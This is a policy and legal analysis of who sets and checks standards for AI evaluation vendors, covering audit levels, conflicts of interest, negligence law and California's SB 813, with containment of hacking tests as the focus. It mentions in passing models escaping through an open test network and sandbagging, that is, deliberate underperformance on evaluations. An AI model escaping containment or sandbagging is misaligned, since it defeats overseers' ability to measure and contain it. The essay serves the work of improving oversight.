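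## Who writes the standard, who checks it, and what compliance is worth in court

An evaluation vendor has to produce valid results and keep the model away from other people's computers, but no single published standard appears to cover both. Several organisations have written partial standards, which are mostly voluntary and contain much more about results than about containment. Which of these becomes widely accepted matters to outsiders, because a court may use it as a guide to what a careful vendor would have done.

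### What the existing documents cover

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how large developers use outside assessors. Its discussion of validity is useful. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles, and might rerun tests whose results fall close to a danger threshold. The paper also lists independent judgement among the features of a good assessment. But the Forum presents all this as its members' practice and says that prescribed standards did not yet exist, so a vendor could hardly violate the document.

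*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more precise advice. One common error is to adjust the prompts until a model does well and then report its score on the same tasks. To avoid this, the tester should set aside a few tasks for experiments, typically use 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts, and keep the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. An auditor could check whether the tester did this. The document also recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential, but the purpose is to stop models from looking up answers. It does not cover tests of agents, which include the hacking exercises that went wrong.

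NIST has outlined a broader framework for testing all kinds of AI, designed to fit with international standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. The request makes sense, because a framework that covers both credit-scoring programs and hacking agents is unlikely to explain how to isolate a network.

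The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 has a much longer record. Laboratories that test drinking water or steel use it to show their competence. It requires them to validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty of their measurements, keep technical records, and identify and reduce threats to their impartiality. Its rules about the laboratory's surroundings are meant to protect the result, for example by keeping dust out of a sample. Under the same rules, a vendor would have to close its network because an open one might distort the score, and any protection for third parties would be incidental.

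The EU's Code of Practice binds the developers that signed it. It requires their evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and it calls for outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a short standard, AEF-1, that focuses on independence, access and transparency.

| Document | Valid results | Independence | Safety of the test environment |
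|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum report | Describes members' practice | Lists it as a feature of good assessments | Expects assessors to protect developers' secrets |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Detailed advice | No specific rules | Closes the network to prevent cheating |
| NIST outline | General framework | Not its main subject | Not its main subject |
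| ISO/IEC 17025 | Detailed requirements | Detailed requirements | Protects the result, not outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires validity and reproducibility | Defines it | Mainly protects confidential information |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Not their main subject | Not their main subject | Their main subject |

The quickest way to fill the gap would be to use ISO/IEC 17025 as the base and add a technical annex on containment, with pass conditions such as a failed connection attempt from every test machine. NIST seems best placed to write the annex because it houses the US testing centre, helped write the containment practices and already runs an accreditation programme for laboratories. A full international standard often takes about three years, which is too long when models improve every few months.

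### Four ways to check a vendor

Self-declaration is the cheapest check. Anthropic uses a version of it by asking outside testers to commit to its conditions. A vendor can sign at once, and a customer may be able to sue if the declaration is false. But an honest vendor can be wrong. If Irregular believed its network was closed, it could have signed in good faith while models were leaving through it.

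An audit by the customer is stronger, because a developer can insist on inspecting the network before it supplies a model. But a vendor shared by four competing developers might face four separate audits, and each developer's engineers would see systems that hold the others' tests. One independent auditor that reports to all the customers would cost less and reveal less to competitors. Customers also may not be especially good at this check, since none of Irregular's customers is known to have noticed the open network before July.

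Accreditation means that an independent body formally recognises a laboratory as competent to perform particular tests. Under ISO/IEC 17025, assessors examine the laboratory's records, watch its staff at work and return at intervals. They also expect it to compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. Vendors could do this by testing the same open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and checking whether their scores agree. The main difficulty is that AI testing has few of the settled methods that an accreditor needs to assess a laboratory.

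A government can go further and forbid auditors to work without its permission. CIO Dive reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), one of them requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from then on. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register.

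The register probably will not cover hacking tests. The companion law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A vendor that only measures how well a model breaks into computers is probably not assessing those controls. SB 813 also creates a voluntary status for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The state must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it decides how to suspend or remove them, and neither law addresses containment more directly than that.

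Congress is considering a similar system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a federal draft from June 2026 that would have a national centre license verification organisations, set their standards of practice and discipline them. In July the draft's sponsors introduced part of it in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Anthropic has also proposed that governments explore licensing evaluators.

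Licensing is a weaker tool when developers share vendors and only a few vendors can do the work. Suspending one vendor's licence could stop several developers' safety tests at once, so a regulator would be reluctant to use its main sanction. A power to suspend only one environment or one type of test would be more credible.

### Assurance levels for the testers

An audit report is more useful if readers know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but they don't consider the top two feasible yet.

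The levels were designed for developers, but the same scale could describe audits of a vendor. The right-hand column below is one possible adaptation.

| Level | Audit of a developer | Audit of a vendor's containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company | The auditor reads the vendor's policies and watches staff check one environment |
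| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of its risks | The auditor reads network logs, interviews engineers and tests a sample of environments |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller review of systems and processes | The auditor's own equipment checks every environment continuously |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception | The auditor can also detect hidden machines and false logs |

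Level 1 would be too weak for a vendor that runs hacking tests. Suppose 5 per cent of its environments have an open connection. An auditor that checks one environment has a 5 per cent chance of finding the problem. Checking 20 at random raises the chance to about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the auditor would have to check 59 to reach 95 per cent.

The upper levels look more achievable for a vendor's network than for a whole developer, because an auditor can directly test whether a machine can reach the internet. Machines that the vendor leaves out of the audit are harder to find, but the developers who hire the vendor could help. Every action in a test passes through the developer's interface to the model, so the developer's records would show runs from those machines.

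Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A vendor's certificate should therefore lapse when somebody changes the network template. They warn against judging one component in isolation. In the Irregular tests, an audit of Irregular's machines alone would have missed the prompt that Anthropic wrote, so the auditor should follow at least one complete test through both companies.

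Somebody would still have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could reasonably supervise evaluation vendors as well, since many of the same organisations do both audits and evaluations.

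### When developers pay the testers and write their rules

Developers pay commercial vendors and have written many of the rules those vendors follow. This conflict of interest is more worrying for test results than for containment. A developer whose model escapes may face lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has good reason to want testing done on a closed network, though it also wants results in three days. It has much less reason to welcome a finding that its new model is too dangerous to release.

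The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Evaluation vendors work in a very different business, and nobody has shown that they skew their results. But the experiment suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor can greatly affect what the auditor reports.

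California's new laws leave the basic arrangement in place. Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. The EU Code's definition also covers financial dependence, which could make it a much stricter test. A vendor that gets a quarter of its income from each of four customers might not count as independent of any of them.

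An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version is weaker, barring them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, which seems sensible because testers and developers recruit from the same small group.

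Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum starting it. Vendors would then depend less on any one customer. But the Forum is the developers' own organisation, so the fund would need an independent board to choose the vendors. Otherwise, a vendor that upset one developer might worry about losing work from all of them. Anthropic's proposal mentions government money as an alternative to pooled funding.

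Some nonprofits avoid the problem by refusing the money. METR won't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. But it still depends on developers for access, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that it had limited information about the model and that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model (Future of Life Institute, 2026). An independence rule that covers only money would not address an evaluator's dependence on developers for access.

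### How a voluntary standard reaches a jury

Most standards enter a negligence case as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as a strong sign of carelessness. Compliance helps the defendant but by default doesn't guarantee success. Ignoring a good standard therefore hurts a vendor's case more than following one helps it.

The classic case on the limits of industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable even though many tug owners did not supply receivers. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new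 and available devices", and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

Hand also found that the tug business had no settled custom on radios, and evaluation vendors were in a similar position in early 2026. A vendor that skipped a network check could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too, or that the UK's AI Security Institute once gave hacking tests open internet access by default. The check is cheap and familiar, as a radio was by 1928. The case is less helpful to a claimant when the precaution is newer or more expensive, such as software that blocks a model's actions before they take effect.

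The same reasoning applies to a written standard. If developers and vendors agreed on rules that omitted the network check, a jury could still find that a vendor who followed them had been careless. Timing will matter in the known cases, though, because most of the containment guidance for these tests appeared after the intrusions.

A contract can also make a standard binding. If the vendor then fails to meet it, the developer can bring a claim without proving carelessness, as with a security warranty, while someone outside the contract can only use the failure as helpful evidence.

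A statute can give a standard more force. When a defendant violates a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. California's SB 813 avoids this result by creating no liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard under the law. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026 would require large developers to hire auditors who follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards barely exist for AI, so the first organisation to write a credible one could have a lot of influence.

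### California's retreat from a safe harbour

A safe harbour limits or removes the liability of a company that meets a set standard. California's SB 813 began as a very broad safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

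| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Provide a defence to everything except intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took due care |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The defence would rarely have helped a vendor in Irregular's position, because an unreleased model is unlikely to have a certificate. But the March 2025 version also dealt directly with "security vendors", which it defined as outside companies that evaluate a model's safety and security, and it required the certifying bodies to certify that these vendors took heightened care. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a similar duty was still in the bill in January 2026. The final law has no equivalent, so in the year the intrusions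 became public, California dropped the provision that best fitted companies like Irregular.

The clause that survived changes very little for now. In a case about harm from a defendant's development, modification or use of AI, it makes an audit performed under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. This applies whatever the audit found, so a plaintiff could presumably use a bad audit against the defendant. The law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria.

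Supporters of a safe harbour argue that it would give companies a strong reason to adopt a voluntary standard. Expert bodies could also update their rules faster than a legislature can. The certainty might be worth even more to a small vendor, because one lawsuit could cost more than the vendor earns in a year, and an insurer could price the remaining risk more easily. A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 partly because they thought it would encourage companies to keep up with the best available precautions.

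The Senate committee's analysis makes a strong case against immunity. Victims would bear losses caused by other people's carelessness, and a certified company would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Certifying bodies that compete for customers might also lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies, which gives it an interest in the outcome but doesn't make its arguments wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that even conditional immunity could freeze safety practice while people still understand the technology poorly.

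The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, made perhaps the strongest objection to immunity. If a standard is good, a company can already use its compliance to persuade a jury that it was careful. Immunity makes the most difference to the verdict when the standard is inadequate, and then it protects the wrong party. A vendor could reply that winning at trial is still expensive and that a safe harbour might end a weak case early, but that is a better argument for a quicker procedure than for immunity.

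A rebuttable presumption is a compromise in which the court assumes that a certified company took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. Ohio's House Bill 628 would create one for developers and deployers of verified AI and make both licensing and verification voluntary, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The bill was still in a House committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the federal draft included a three-year clause restricting state laws, so state bills of this kind may not last even if they pass.

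A presumption can also add little, because the claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. California's April 2025 version would have let a claimant overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it would have made little difference to claimants with such evidence. It could have mattered to an outsider without records who wanted a jury to infer carelessness from the escape itself. A stronger version might require clear and convincing evidence, but that would be harsh on an outsider when the vendor holds most of the records.

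For evaluation vendors, the presumption would be fairer if it applied to a single run rather than to the whole company. The vendor would benefit only if complete records showed that the environment had passed the required checks before and during that run. An outsider could defeat the presumption by showing that someone at the vendor knew of a fault or had tampered with the check. The rule would reward precautions that protect outsiders. It would not have protected Irregular, whose chief executive says nobody had configured the isolation controls.
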